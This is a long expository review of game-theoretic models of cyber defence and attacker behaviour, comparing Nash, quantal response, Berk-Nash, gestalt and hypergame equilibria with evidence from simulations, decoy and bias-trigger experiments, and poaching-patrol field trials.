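| Conjectural learning, 2 lookaheads, 1 model | Berk-Nash equilibrium | 6.7 |
| Conjectural learning, 1 lookahead, 192 models | Berk-Nash equilibrium | 29.9 |
| Conjectural learning, 4 lookaheads, 192 models | Berk-Nash equilibrium | 194.6 |
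| Proximal policy optimisation | Best response to a fixed attacker | 9.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Approximate Nash equilibrium | About 919 |
| Fictitious play | Approximate Nash equilibrium | About 4,800 |

Hammar and colleagues conclude that their method converges faster than current reinforcement learning techniques, which learn by trial and error. But they warn that a direct comparison "is not feasible", because the other methods are designed to find different solutions and make different assumptions about the players' information and computing power. Fictitious play, for example, assumes correct models and unlimited computing power. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, was faster than all but one of the eight versions of conjectural learning they timed, though it had the easier task of facing an attacker who never changed strategy. The timed runs modelled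 only ten servers, not 64.

Conjectural learning was compared with Snort, a widely used program that detects and blocks intrusions, on the virtual system itself. One version of Snort blocked traffic that caused high-priority alerts, and another blocked traffic that caused medium-priority alerts. Of the three, only conjectural learning did well at both sparing legitimate users and stopping attacks. It and the high-priority version blocked the least traffic from legitimate users, and it and the medium-priority version blocked the most attack traffic.

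Halfway through the test, the share of user traffic causing high-priority alerts rose from 5% to 30%, and the share of attack traffic causing them rose from 30% to 80%. A rule of blocking all such traffic would then have stopped six times as much legitimate traffic as before. Unlike a fixed rule, a defender who notices the change can weigh the costs again.

However, the test provides little evidence about learning with wrong models, because the defender considered only two patterns of alerts, the true ones before and after the change. The attacker also attacked at every step regardless of what the defender did, so the test didn't show how well the method works against an opponent who adapts.

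### When the environment keeps changing

The learning result requires the true parameters to stay fixed. In a simulation where the number of users kept changing, the defender's beliefs never settled. A defender can likewise keep an attacker's beliefs from settling by using moving target defence.

Even a single change can cause a long delay, because Bayes' rule gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose the two-server defender considers models in which A receives 10% or 50% of attacks, and the true rate is 10% for the first 100 attacks. The defender becomes almost certain of the 10% model and covers B. If the rate then jumps to 50%, the defender takes about 70 more attacks on average to switch to A. During that delay, it loses an average of 2 per attack, instead of the 0.5 it would lose by covering A. After 1,000 attacks at the old rate, the delay would be about 720 attacks.

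A defender could react faster by giving less weight to old evidence, but would then also react more to random fluctuations. The change in the Snort test came after only 50 steps, so the test doesn't show how quickly the method would adapt after a long quiet period.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used learning with wrong models to plan responses to break-ins. Hammar and Li (2025), in *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning*, combine Bayesian updating with a method that simplifies planning by restricting beliefs to a limited set of values. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), a large language model reads system logs, simulates possible responses and revises its conjecture about the attack when events don't match the simulation. The aim is to restore the network as quickly as possible. *A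 Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) addresses the mathematics of decision problems that have no fixed end.

*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when people who learn from wrong models can survive in competition with others. In the two-server example, a wrong model can't help the defender if the attacker responds optimally to the actual coverage, because no value of p brings the loss below 0.8. When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, a wrong belief could work like a commitment and make opponents respond more favourably.

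*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) studies players who use a simplified model to estimate the combined influence of others in a network. The same idea changes the result for Chen and Zhu's ten identical households. Suppose each household watches three of its nine neighbours and assumes that the benefit from all nine is some multiple of the benefit from those three. If it can observe the total benefit, it will learn that the multiple is three and invest 2.27, as it would with full attention, instead of 1.47. But a household can rarely measure how much its neighbours' security has protected it, especially if it has never had a break-in.

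## What each concept predicts a defender will do

In the two-server example, the same defender covers server A 80% of the time under one concept and always under another. The table compares the predictions. The two rows with error-prone players use a precision of λ = 1. The Berk-Nash defender considers only two models, both wrong. In one, A receives 50% of attacks, and in the other, 90%.

| Concept | What is limited | Whose limits | Strategic attacker? | Does play settle? | Cover on A | Expected loss |
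|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nothing | Nobody's | Yes | Depends on how players adjust | 80% | 0.80 |
| Quantal response | Accuracy of choice | Both sides' | Yes, with errors | Yes, if both adjust by the logit formula | 81% | 0.79 |
| Commitment against a noisy attacker | Accuracy of choice | Attacker's | Yes, with errors | Yes, the defender fixes the odds | 93% | 0.71 |
| Gestalt Nash | Attention | Defenders' | No | Yes, for a fixed pattern of attention | No entry | No entry |
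| Evolutionary play | Reasoning | Both sides' | Adapts without planning | No | Cycles around 80% | Averages 0.80 |
| Hypergame, aware defender | Knowledge of the game | Attacker's | Yes, but deceived | Until the attacker learns the truth | 100% | 0.20 |
| Berk-Nash | Models considered | Defender's | Yes | Yes here, but not in every game | 100% | 1.00 |

The defenders can't be ranked by their losses, because each faces a different attacker. A defender who always covers A loses 1 − q on average, where q is the probability that the attacker hits A. That loss is 0.20 against the deceived attacker, who hits A 80% of the time, 0.51 against the attacker in quantal response equilibrium, 0.80 against the Nash attacker, and 1.00 against an attacker who always hits B. The hypergame and Berk-Nash defenders do the same thing, and one loses five times as much as the other only because their attackers differ.

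Most of the coverage figures also depend on the details of the case. A hypergame defender who doesn't know about the deception covers A 80% of the time, and so does the Berk-Nash defender if the list includes a third wrong model.

### Why gestalt equilibrium has no entry

The households in Chen and Zhu's model choose how much to spend and whom to watch, so the model predicts amounts of money, such as $1,470 for each of the ten identical households that can watch three neighbours. They don't choose which server to cover, and the model has no attacker choosing between A and B.

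Economists have used interdependent security games to study defenders who share a risk, such as airlines that accept each other's transferred baggage. In these games, the analyst has to know in advance how likely an attack is. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) adds an attacker who chooses targets deliberately, so the equilibrium determines the probability of an attack. In such a game, inattentive households would face an attack probability q that depends on their spending.

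The closest match to a gestalt defender is the half-attentive defender in Gabaix's sparsity model, who covers server A 65% of the time. But that defender overlooks part of the difference between the two servers rather than other defenders' spending.

### Description, recommendation or resting point

"The defender covers A 80% of the time" can describe what defenders do, recommend what they should do, or state the result an algorithm converges to. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, distinguish five aims of research on learning among several players, including computing an equilibrium, describing how people learn, and advising a player how to earn more. They found these aims "often left implicit and conflated". Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of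 Game Theory*, holds that game theory examines the concepts people use to reason about conflict and does not try to describe or predict behaviour.

The readings can diverge widely, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. This is good advice for someone who wants to avoid losing on average. Fictitious play, in which players respond to the frequencies of their opponents' past moves, also leads to this equilibrium. But the equilibrium does not describe how champions play. Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium players never win the world championships. The 2005 winner, who beat a field of 495 entrants, said he had tried to read his competitors' minds.

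Security researchers often mix different interpretations of equilibrium. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* describes equilibrium analysis as useful for both prediction and decision support, then warns that play may not converge when threats and systems keep changing. Chen and Zhu claim that an equilibrium's patterns match real-world observations, that the same equilibrium provides usable security policies, and that their algorithm finds it.

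In the two-server example, Nash equilibrium is strongest as a recommendation, because p = 0.8 limits the expected loss to 0.80 whatever the attacker does. Quantal response equilibrium makes sense only as a description, because its 81% includes the defender's own mistakes. If the attacker couldn't see the coverage, a defender who believed the theory's forecast of the attacker would always cover A and lose 0.51 instead of 0.79.

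The commitment to cover A 93% of the time is a recommendation for the defender based on a description of the attacker. It can therefore be tested with data on attackers but not with data on what defenders do, and it could still be good advice even if no real defender followed it. The same is true of the aware defender in a hypergame, whose decision to cover A every time is only as good as the evidence that the attacker believes the false documents.

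Evolutionary models mainly describe populations. Shoham and colleagues mention that theorists also use replicator dynamics to compute equilibria in symmetric games. But the two-server populations cycle without ever settling, and coverage of A falls to 37% at the lowest point, which nobody would advise a defender to allow.

A gestalt Nash equilibrium is a resting point of Chen and Zhu's algorithm. As a description of how defenders behave, it still needs data to support it. It is poor advice for a household, which would do better in the model if it noticed more. It might be more useful to a regulator, since Chen and Zhu suggest that predictions of the overall risk could guide security standards, contracts and cyber insurance.

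Berk-Nash equilibrium describes where learning ends, if it ends. But Esponda and Pouzo found that players who optimise exactly can't reach some of these equilibria, whatever open-minded beliefs they start from. Players can reach any of them if they consider only the present round and make small mistakes that die out over time. Hammar and colleagues use a variant of the concept to describe the steady state of their defence method, and they also present the method as a source of effective strategies. The defender who loses 1.00 in every round is in a steady state too, so evidence that the method is effective has to come from its performance.

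### When 80% coverage is not Nash equilibrium

An auditor can't conclude that a defender is playing the Nash strategy just because the defender covered A on 80% of days. A quantal response defender with a precision of about 0.92 also covers A 80% of the time, and the defenders in an evolutionary cycle do so on average. At a precision of 1, the quantal response defender covers A 81% of the time, and telling that from 80% reliably would take more than 10,000 independent observations.

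Changing a payoff distinguishes the two concepts much better. If the defender loses 9 instead of 4 when an attack on A succeeds, and the attacker's gain stays at 4, coverage remains at 80% in Nash equilibrium. In quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, it rises from 81% to 92%, because error-prone defenders respond to their own losses. Fewer than 100 independent observations would usually be enough to distinguish 80% from 92%.

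The test assumes that precision doesn't change with the payoff. Haile and colleagues recommended comparing related games, and Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, worked out how to do this without assuming the logit formula. In their design, people play a series of heads-or-tails games in which the experimenter varies one payoff for each player. The analyst assumes only that each person values money the same way, and makes errors in the same pattern, from game to game.

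The extra flexibility helps avoid false rejections. In simulations, Hoelzemann and colleagues generated choices from quantal response equilibrium, then tested the theory on them under wrong assumptions about errors or the value of money. A test that should have rejected the true theory 5% of the time sometimes did so more than 90% of the time. Their flexible test kept to the intended rate, and it rejected the theory for nearly all the data they generated from a level-k model. A rejection doesn't identify the cause, which may be that people have mistaken beliefs about their opponents, care about their opponents' payoffs, or weigh probabilities unevenly.

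The auditor needs dated records of both coverage and attacks to detect a cycle. In Nash equilibrium, coverage varies from month to month only by chance. Under the replicator equation, coverage rises whenever A receives more than 20% of attacks and falls whenever A receives less, so it peaks some time after attacks on A do. A cycle wouldn't prove that organisations copy each other, since a single defender who learns from experience can also produce one. Researchers would have to check whether defenders change their coverage after seeing other organisations' results or after their own losses.

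Coverage of 93% is ambiguous too. It is the best commitment against a noisy attacker and close to the best against an attacker who distorts probabilities with α = 0.5. It is also the mean coverage in a population of defenders who reason two steps ahead on average. Researchers can tell the two attackers apart from the attack log, since the one who distorts probabilities always hits A and the noisy one does so only about 34% of the time. They can tell the population from a committed defender by following individuals. A committed defender leaves A uncovered on about 7 days in 100, while most defenders in the population never do and the few who choose at random do so half the time.

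### One server always covered

A defender who always covers A may be exploiting a deceived attacker or may be stuck with a wrong model. Both cases produce the same coverage log, but their attack logs differ. In the Berk-Nash example every attack hits B, so a single attack on A rules that equilibrium out. The deceived attacker hits B only 20% of the time, so the chance of three attacks on B in a row is 0.8%.

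The defender's forecasts, recorded in advance, are even more informative. The defender who exploits the deception correctly expects 80% of attacks to hit A and an average loss of 0.20. The defender with the wrong model expects half the attacks to hit A and a loss of 0.50, but loses 1.00.

Coverage over time also helps distinguish the two defenders. If the attacker discovers the deception and moves to B, a defender who was exploiting the attacker's false belief should notice and start covering B at least some of the time, while a defender with the wrong model would keep covering A.

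A third possibility is a satisficer who accepts a worst-case loss of 1.00 and happened to start by always covering A. This defender isn't surprised to lose 1.00. Lowering the acceptable loss to 0.80 would restart the satisficer's search, but it wouldn't change what the defender with the wrong model does, because that defender believes the expected loss is already 0.50.

### Why defenders spend too little

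Spending too little on security can result from limited attention, distorted probabilities or ordinary free-riding, in which people rely on protection that others pay for. The size of the losses doesn't show which is the cause, because losses can rise sharply even without bias. In Abdallah and colleagues' simulations of an industrial control system with two unbiased defenders, the total loss was 462% higher with the most links between the defenders' networks than with the fewest.

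An analyst could easily blame inattention for underinvestment that is mostly due to something else. In Chen and Zhu's example of ten identical households, each invests $1,470 under limited attention and $2,270 under full attention, but would have to invest $12,500 to minimise the total cost to all ten. Inattention therefore accounts for only about 7% of the shortfall. The rest arises because each household ignores how its spending benefits its neighbours.

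Economists often call that neglect free-riding too, but a free-rider in the usual sense spends less because others spend more, like the administrators who leave a fault for someone else to fix.

An experimenter could distinguish this kind of free-riding from inattention by showing one of the ten households what all nine neighbours spend. In Chen and Zhu's model, that household's investment then rises from $1,470 to about $1,910. If neighbours' spending instead reduces the need for one's own, with an influence of the same size but the opposite sign, the household's investment falls from about $1,090 to $760. A free-rider who already knew what the neighbours spent wouldn't react.

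The experimenter should first ask the household how much it believes its neighbours spend. If it had overestimated their spending, learning the true amount could lower its own investment even without free-riding.

To measure the neglected benefit to others, the experimenter should keep the information the same and change who gains. A landlord who owned all ten homes would count the benefits each home gives the others, and so would households that received a payment equal to the benefit they gave their neighbours. If spending rises sharply under such an arrangement, even though nobody can see more than before, inattention wasn't the main problem.

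In the attack-graph model of Abdallah and colleagues, a defender who distorts probabilities spends the whole budget but puts too little of it on the steps every intruder must pass. The distortion therefore shows in how the defender divides the money rather than in the total.

Other habits can produce a similar division, so Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, measured people's distortion of probabilities separately from the defence task. They used choices between lotteries and a second task that resembled a network. In one of their networks, an intruder can take either of two routes, which share one step and have two further steps each. The table shows how three kinds of defender would divide a budget of 24, and the chance that an attack then succeeds.

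| Defender | Shared step | Each of the other four | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 24 | 0 | 27% |
| Distorts probabilities (α = 0.6) | 18.96 | 1.26 | 31% |
| Spreads money evenly | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45% |

If distortion is the cause, people with more of it should move more money away from the shared step, but they should behave like everyone else in networks where distortion doesn't change the best plan. The second condition is essential because Woods and colleagues found a correlation even in such networks, which suggests that their measure picked up something besides distortion.

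Another useful test is to show defenders the overall probability that an attack succeeds under each plan. Repeating the odds at each step won't help, because defenders in these models already know those odds and misjudge them one at a time. But the distortion never reverses the order of two probabilities, so a defender who compares the overall risks of two complete plans will still pick the safer one. In the earlier attack-graph example, attacks succeed 0.25% of the time under the accurate plan and 0.67% under the biased one. A defender who was only distorting probabilities should switch to the accurate plan after seeing these figures. One who likes to spread money evenly, or wants to stop intruders as early as possible, might not.

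### Too little attention or the wrong model

Limited attention and a wrong model can both lead a defender to ignore useful evidence. *Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018) describes the same problem in research on consumers who fail to use available information. Some consumers find that searching for or processing the information takes too much effort, while others have a mistaken view of the world or don't have the relevant fact in mind. The paper reports that most studies don't distinguish these causes empirically, and that most highly cited ones assume one of them.

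An experimenter can tell the two kinds of defender apart in the two-server example by first changing how easy the information is to use, then which explanations the defender considers. For the defender with half attention, a prominent display of the servers' true values that takes no effort to read should raise coverage of A from 65% to 80%. A clearer display of past attacks won't change what the Berk-Nash defender does, because that defender already sees every attack and counts it correctly. That defender needs a new hypothesis, such as one in which A receives 10% of attacks.

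The two changes have to be made separately. If a security adviser shows a defender a clear chart of attacks and remarks that hardly any of them hit A, the adviser has both made the evidence easier to use and suggested a new model. If the defender then changes course, the adviser won't know which change caused this.

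## What experiments and field data show

Researchers have tested models of error-prone attackers using thousands of games played by paid volunteers. They have also studied whether defenders distort probabilities and how skilled hackers react to decoys. Support for gestalt Nash, hyper Nash and Berk-Nash equilibrium still comes mainly from mathematics and simulation.

### Do attackers choose as the models predict?

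Much of the evidence on attackers comes from an online game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates, and the player chooses one gate to open. For each gate, the screen shows the probability that it is guarded, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught.

In the extended version of a study first published in 2011, Yang and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They combined seven sets of payoffs with ten ways of placing the guards, and between 80 and 91 people played each of the 70 games. With all seven sets of payoffs, guard placements designed for logit attackers earned the defender significantly more than the worst-case strategy. With six of the seven, they also earned significantly more than placements designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

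One gate carried a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 for the attacker, so two rival methods, which allowed only for small mistakes, guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time an attack there succeeded.

The logit formula predicted the overall distribution of choices much better than it predicted individual choices. In out-of-sample tests, the gate it rated most likely was wrong for 67% of players, the same error rate as for the model of perfect rationality. But its predicted shares for the eight gates were much closer to the actual shares, at a distance of 0.23 compared with 0.76 for perfect rationality. Part of that gap was inevitable because the perfect-rationality model predicts the same gate for everyone, while the players chose different gates. Prospect theory, which also predicts a single gate, did slightly worse than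 perfect rationality, at a distance of 0.81.

A method called MATCH then beat the plain logit strategies without modelling the attacker's psychology. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a set multiple of the attacker's own loss. Nguyen and colleagues responded with their scoring rule, in which attackers add up weighted coverage, rewards and penalties. They tested it with 547 people, who played 11,102 games in total. The table shows in how many of the 22 payoff sets one method earned the defender significantly more than the other.

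| Attackers | Rival method | Scoring rule better | Rival better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH, tuned and with the scoring rule | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Perfect rationality | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | MATCH | 8 | 3 | 11 |
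| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The second row suggests that much of the advantage came from knowing what attackers look at, and MATCH can use that knowledge too. Nguyen and colleagues also selected payoffs for which the methods recommended different guard placements. This makes differences between the methods easier to detect, but the choice of method may matter less in a typical game.

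The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated precision was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, and they earned more than the workers in 34 of 44 games. They were still far from perfectly rational, which matters because a common objection to laboratory evidence is that real attackers are more skilled than the volunteers.

The fitted weights differed between groups but lead to similar commitments in the two-server example. The best commitment is to cover server A about 69% of the time with the workers' weights, 70% with the experts' and 66% with those from the 24-target game, compared with 80% in the Nash equilibrium.

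In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied deceptive defences in 144 scenarios where the defender's model contained errors. Planning for a logit attacker improved the defender's results by 46% to 175% compared with planning for a perfectly rational one. Because the attackers were modelled, the study can't show how often real attackers follow the logit model.

### Attackers who learn from their last attempt

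A defender who faces the same attackers repeatedly can learn from their choices, but the attackers learn too. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied both kinds of learning in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), using a game about poaching. Players placed a snare in one of 25 cells of a park, knowing the odds of meeting a ranger in each. Nine cells had rangers.

In the first round, every group faced the worst-case strategy. The researchers then fitted a model to the group's choices, placed the rangers accordingly and invited the same people back, for five rounds in all. Each model had its own group of players, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

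In round two, all the established models did significantly worse than the worst-case strategy. In one park layout, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with a version of the scoring rule and −0.18 with the worst-case strategy. In another layout, that model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and two more elaborate models designed for repeated games never did.

The cause was the kind of data rather than the amount. Players in the first round saw only some combinations of coverage and reward, so their choices revealed little about how they would react to other combinations.

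When the original scoring rule was fitted to 48 players' first-round choices in one layout, its weights were 2.88 for coverage and −0.19 for the reward, which would mean that poachers prefer areas with more rangers and fewer animals. With these weights, the two-server defender would always cover A, expecting 91% of attacks to go there and a loss of only 0.09. If the attacker chose the unguarded server instead, the loss would be 1.0.

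Kar and colleagues corrected the sign by allowing for distorted probabilities. Players gave too little weight to low and medium probabilities of meeting a ranger and too much to high ones, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

The defender's best strategy depends on the direction of the attacker's distortion. Against an attacker who follows prospect theory, the two-server defender gains by covering A more than 80% of the time. An attacker with the opposite distortion avoids a well-guarded A, so the defender can move some cover to B.

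Of the players who succeeded in one round, 75% chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. This looks like learning from results, as evolutionary models assume, but stable preferences could explain some of the difference, because people who like lightly guarded cells succeed more often and may return to them anyway.

Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, includes this adaptation and gives less weight to early data. It beat the other models in every round. They developed it after studying play in the first two park layouts, but it also did well in two new ones. They later tested it with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia.

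### From the laboratory to poaching patrols

Real poachers don't see their odds of being caught in each place, and rangers find only some of their snares. Researchers first applied models related to quantal response to patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In 2017, Debarun Kar, Benjamin Ford and others described a replacement called INTERCEPT, which combines decision trees. The trees classify places by their features and past records, without assuming that poachers weigh payoffs.

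INTERCEPT predicted recorded poaching better than the behavioural models did. During a one-month trial, rangers who followed its predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set. The trial had no comparison areas, so it couldn't show how much the predictions had helped.

The same year, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues tested a related model in the same area for five months. Rangers walked about 450 kilometres through places that the model rated as high or low risk. They found about 12 signs of snaring per 100 kilometres in the high-risk places, compared with about one in the low-risk places.

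These trials show that researchers can predict where poachers will strike, but they don't confirm quantal response, because the models that succeeded no longer used it. They also don't show how poachers react once patrols move. Kar and colleagues' laboratory game suggests that a model can fit past attacks well and still fail when the defender acts on it.

### Do defenders show the predicted biases?

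Woods and colleagues asked 91 students at Purdue University to protect a critical machine and analysed the results for 87 of them. In each round, a player divided 24 units of defence among the steps of an attack graph. A computerised attacker then took the weakest route. Each student played ten rounds on each of five networks.

The separate measure of distortion, α, was based on which routes students chose to attack. A fifth of the students had an α of at least 0.95, which is close to accurate, and a fifth had an α below 0.64. The theory predicts how students with different values of α should spend.

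| Feature of the network | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step shared by both routes | More distortion, less spending on the shared step | Partly supported |
| One step that needs no defence | Nobody spends anything there | Only about a third spent nothing |
| One route of five steps and one of two | Students with distortion spend less on the longer route | More than half of all students spent more there |

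Even the support in the first row depends on how the data are analyzed. Three networks had a shared step. In simple correlations, students with less distortion spent more on that step in the first two networks, but not clearly in the third. After Woods and colleagues controlled for other habits, the association was clearest in the third network, weaker in the second and no longer significant in the first.

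The measurement is also doubtful. The estimates of α from routes and from lotteries correlated at only 0.17, which could easily be chance. If distortion were a stable trait, people who showed it in one task should have shown it in the other.

About 40% of the students put fewer units on the shared step than even very strong probability distortion would explain. Many tended to spread their units evenly. Others preferred to stop the attacker early or late on the route, although the game revealed the whole outcome at once. Woods and colleagues estimate that these habits affected allocations in several of the networks. A model with only distorted probabilities therefore leaves out much of what these defenders did.

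Security spending can also go wrong because defences take time to build. Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018) examined this in *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, using a simulated company. Players divided money among prevention, detection and response over five simulated years, during which the company suffered five attacks. Security spending reduced profits at first, but players who waited for an attack before spending usually lost more later.

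The study compared 38 professionals, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with 29 master's students who had none. Across 1,479 complete runs, the groups' best profits did not differ significantly, whether attacks came at fixed or random times. The professionals had no obvious advantage, but this doesn't prove that experience is useless, since a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

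Jalali and colleagues found a significant correlation between the number of runs and the best profit only among the professionals, and they suggest that the professionals learned more from repeated runs. But the correlations were slightly higher for the students (0.39 and 0.34) than for the professionals (0.35 and 0.32). The best of many attempts also tends to be better than the best of a few, even if nobody learns.

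The experiment doesn't test any of the equilibrium concepts directly. It does weaken the argument that experienced managers will avoid mistakes that students make.

*Coping with Digital Extortion* uses quantal response equilibrium to help explain experiments on ransomware. Appeals to defenders to invest in protection and refuse to pay ransoms had limited effect, because the attacker responded by asking for smaller ransoms. The study then added a penalty for paying and let defenders communicate, and the results agreed with the model. Haile and colleagues recommended this kind of test across related games.

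### Do decoys change what skilled attackers do?

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) note that most research on thinking in cybersecurity concerns defenders and much less is known about attackers. Red teamers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, are the closest substitute researchers can easily recruit.

In the Tularosa study, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 red teamers attack a test network over two days. Some faced decoy machines and others didn't, and the researchers told only some participants in each group about deception. The attackers who had both decoys and a warning behaved most differently from those who had neither.

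The red teamers who received a warning didn't learn which machines were decoys, and a perfectly rational attacker in that position would also slow down and check. The finding therefore need not contradict the hypergame result that deception works best on an attacker who doesn't suspect it. The study supports the use of decoys, but it doesn't show that attackers reason as a hypergame predicts.

### Can defenders trigger attackers' biases?

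IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, runs the *ReSCIND* programme, which goes beyond decoys and tries to exploit attackers' mental shortcuts. For one of its projects, described in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 61 people who had passed a hacking skills test. Each had two days to steal data from a simulated business network of 38 machines, 13 of which led to the target.

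Two groups, 41 people in total, attacked a network containing "triggers" designed to provoke particular biases, and a third group of 20 attacked the same network without them. One trigger was a set of accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights. An attacker who ignored how often such names mislead might try them without checking. Another was a note with stolen passwords, which offered a faster but riskier route than a methodical attack.

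The clearest result is that the second trigger group wasted more effort than the group without triggers. It aimed 49.5% of its commands at the 13 useful machines, compared with 67.8% for the group without triggers. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. One machine near the start of the route also recorded more security alerts when triggers were present, so the attackers were easier to detect.

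The effect on progress was less certain. People without triggers got further, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0495). Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages, which limited how much the groups could differ. The groups also took part in different months.

The experiment doesn't show that the triggers worked through the intended biases. The comparison network had no extra accounts or notes, so attackers on the network with the triggers may have wasted time simply because they had more to investigate. A better comparison network would include equally noticeable material with no psychological bait. The results for individual triggers add to the doubt. The fake administrator accounts produced no clear change in how attackers used such accounts, and a command that unexpectedly closed the attacker's session didn't clearly increase attempts to reconnect.

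Researchers can also measure attackers' biases separately, then check whether the people with the strongest bias fall for the matching trap most often. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) gave expert red teamers surveys of cognitive bias before sending them on missions in a test network. Charles River Analytics, a US company, ran a ReSCIND experiment on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, and has released the data.

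*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) examines attackers who trust small samples too much. This bias could help or hurt a defender who uses deception. In the two-server example, an attacker who found A covered twice in a row might give up a false belief sooner than the defender wants. The same attacker might accept a false belief after seeing only one or two planted files.

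### Where tests on people are still missing

The evidence for evolutionary models is indirect. Participants playing poachers in Kar and colleagues' experiment reacted to their own successes and failures but couldn't copy each other, so the experiment doesn't show successful strategies spreading through a population. The Teesside team's comparison with incident data doesn't show this either.

Berk-Nash equilibrium is supported by even less evidence from human behaviour in security. Hammar and colleagues tested an algorithm against a scripted attacker, a test that can't show whether people with wrong models learn as the theory predicts.

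The only evidence for gestalt Nash equilibrium comes from Chen and Zhu's simulations. The decoy experiments support one premise of hyper Nash equilibrium, that false information changes what attackers do, but many other theories share that premise.

### A decisive test of gestalt Nash equilibrium

An experimenter could give ten people the roles of Chen and Zhu's identical households and pay them according to the model's cost function. In each round, a player could look at the investments of none, three or all nine of the others. The model predicts average investments of 1.25, 1.47 and 2.27, respectively.

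The middle group is the real test, because its members will also invest 2.27 if they assume that the six households they can't see resemble the three they can. The experimenter should ask members what they believe about those six. Players shouldn't learn their total benefit between rounds, because they could use it to work out what they had missed.

Laboratory network games give some reason to doubt that people ignore what they can't see. In games where one person's effort makes other people's effort more worthwhile, participants respond to the average behaviour of their friends and treat it as typical. Because well-connected people appear in many friendship circles and tend to do more, this raises effort. But the experimenters decided whom each participant could see, so these games didn't test gestalt equilibrium's predictions about whom people choose to watch.

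A second part of the test should therefore examine which neighbours people choose to watch. Suppose one computerised neighbour makes a fixed investment of 1.2 and has an influence of 2, while the others make fixed investments of up to 2.2 and have an influence of 1. The first contributes 2.4 to a player's benefit from investing, more than any other neighbour, so a player who follows the model will watch it first. A player who watches the biggest investor will choose a different neighbour. The results support Gestalt Nash equilibrium only if people watch the neighbours and invest the amounts that it predicts.

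Even a successful laboratory test couldn't show how many neighbours real households have time to watch, because the experimenter sets the limit of three.

### A decisive test of hyper Nash equilibrium

The two-server example would make a simple test. One group of attackers would see the servers' true values, and another would see documents that swap them. Neither group would be able to watch the defender before the first attack. Participants would have to agree beforehand that some information in the experiment might be false.

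If the documents changed only what the attackers believe about the game, the deceived group should treat A as the undeceived group treats B. For example, if 60% of undeceived attackers attack B first, about 60% of deceived attackers should attack A first. This comparison works no matter how error-prone people are, so it separates the effect of false beliefs from the effect of imperfect choice.

Under the definition that Kovach and colleagues describe, the equilibrium makes the more demanding prediction that 80% of the deceived group's first attacks will go to A. Logit attackers with λ = 1 would hit A about half the time, and attackers who chose the server they thought was worth more would always hit B. About 20 first attacks would usually be enough to distinguish 80% from 50%.

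A defender who knows about the deception and always covers A has an expected loss of 0.2 if the deceived attackers reason as the equilibrium requires, about 0.5 if they follow the logit formula, and 1.0 if they go straight for the server they think is valuable. So even when a false document misleads attackers, always covering A can be worse than covering it 80% of the time.

Testing Cheng and colleagues' definition requires repeated play in which each side sees the other's past choices but the attacker doesn't learn the servers' real values. If play reaches their equilibrium, the defender covers A 20% of the time and the attacker hits it 20% of the time. If the attacker learns the real values and play reaches the ordinary Nash equilibrium, the attacker still hits A 20% of the time, but the defender covers it 80% of the time. Because the attack rates are the same, the researcher needs the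 coverage log and the attackers' estimates of the values as well as the attack log.

A third group of attackers, who really would earn 1 from A and 4 from B, could show whether the hypergame adds anything to a standard model. In Cheng and colleagues' equilibrium, these attackers behave just like the deceived group. The experimenter could then let the deceived group discover that B pays only 1. If the deceived group had been certain of the false values, only a hypergame rule for revising beliefs predicts what they will do next, and their next attacks would test that prediction.

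## Exploiting a limited attacker or planning for the worst

Most defenders have to choose a strategy without waiting for such experiments. They can either bet on a model of the attacker's limits or use the worst-case strategy, which assumes nothing about how the attacker thinks.

### The case for full rationality

In a zero-sum game, planning for a perfectly rational attacker gives the worst-case strategy. Finding it is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is a straight line. For the two servers, the defender has to

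minimise L, subject to 4(1 − p) ≤ L and p ≤ L.

L is the highest average loss an attack can cause, and the solution is p = 0.8 and L = 0.8. If each guard can go to any target, each additional target adds one variable and a few inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of targets.

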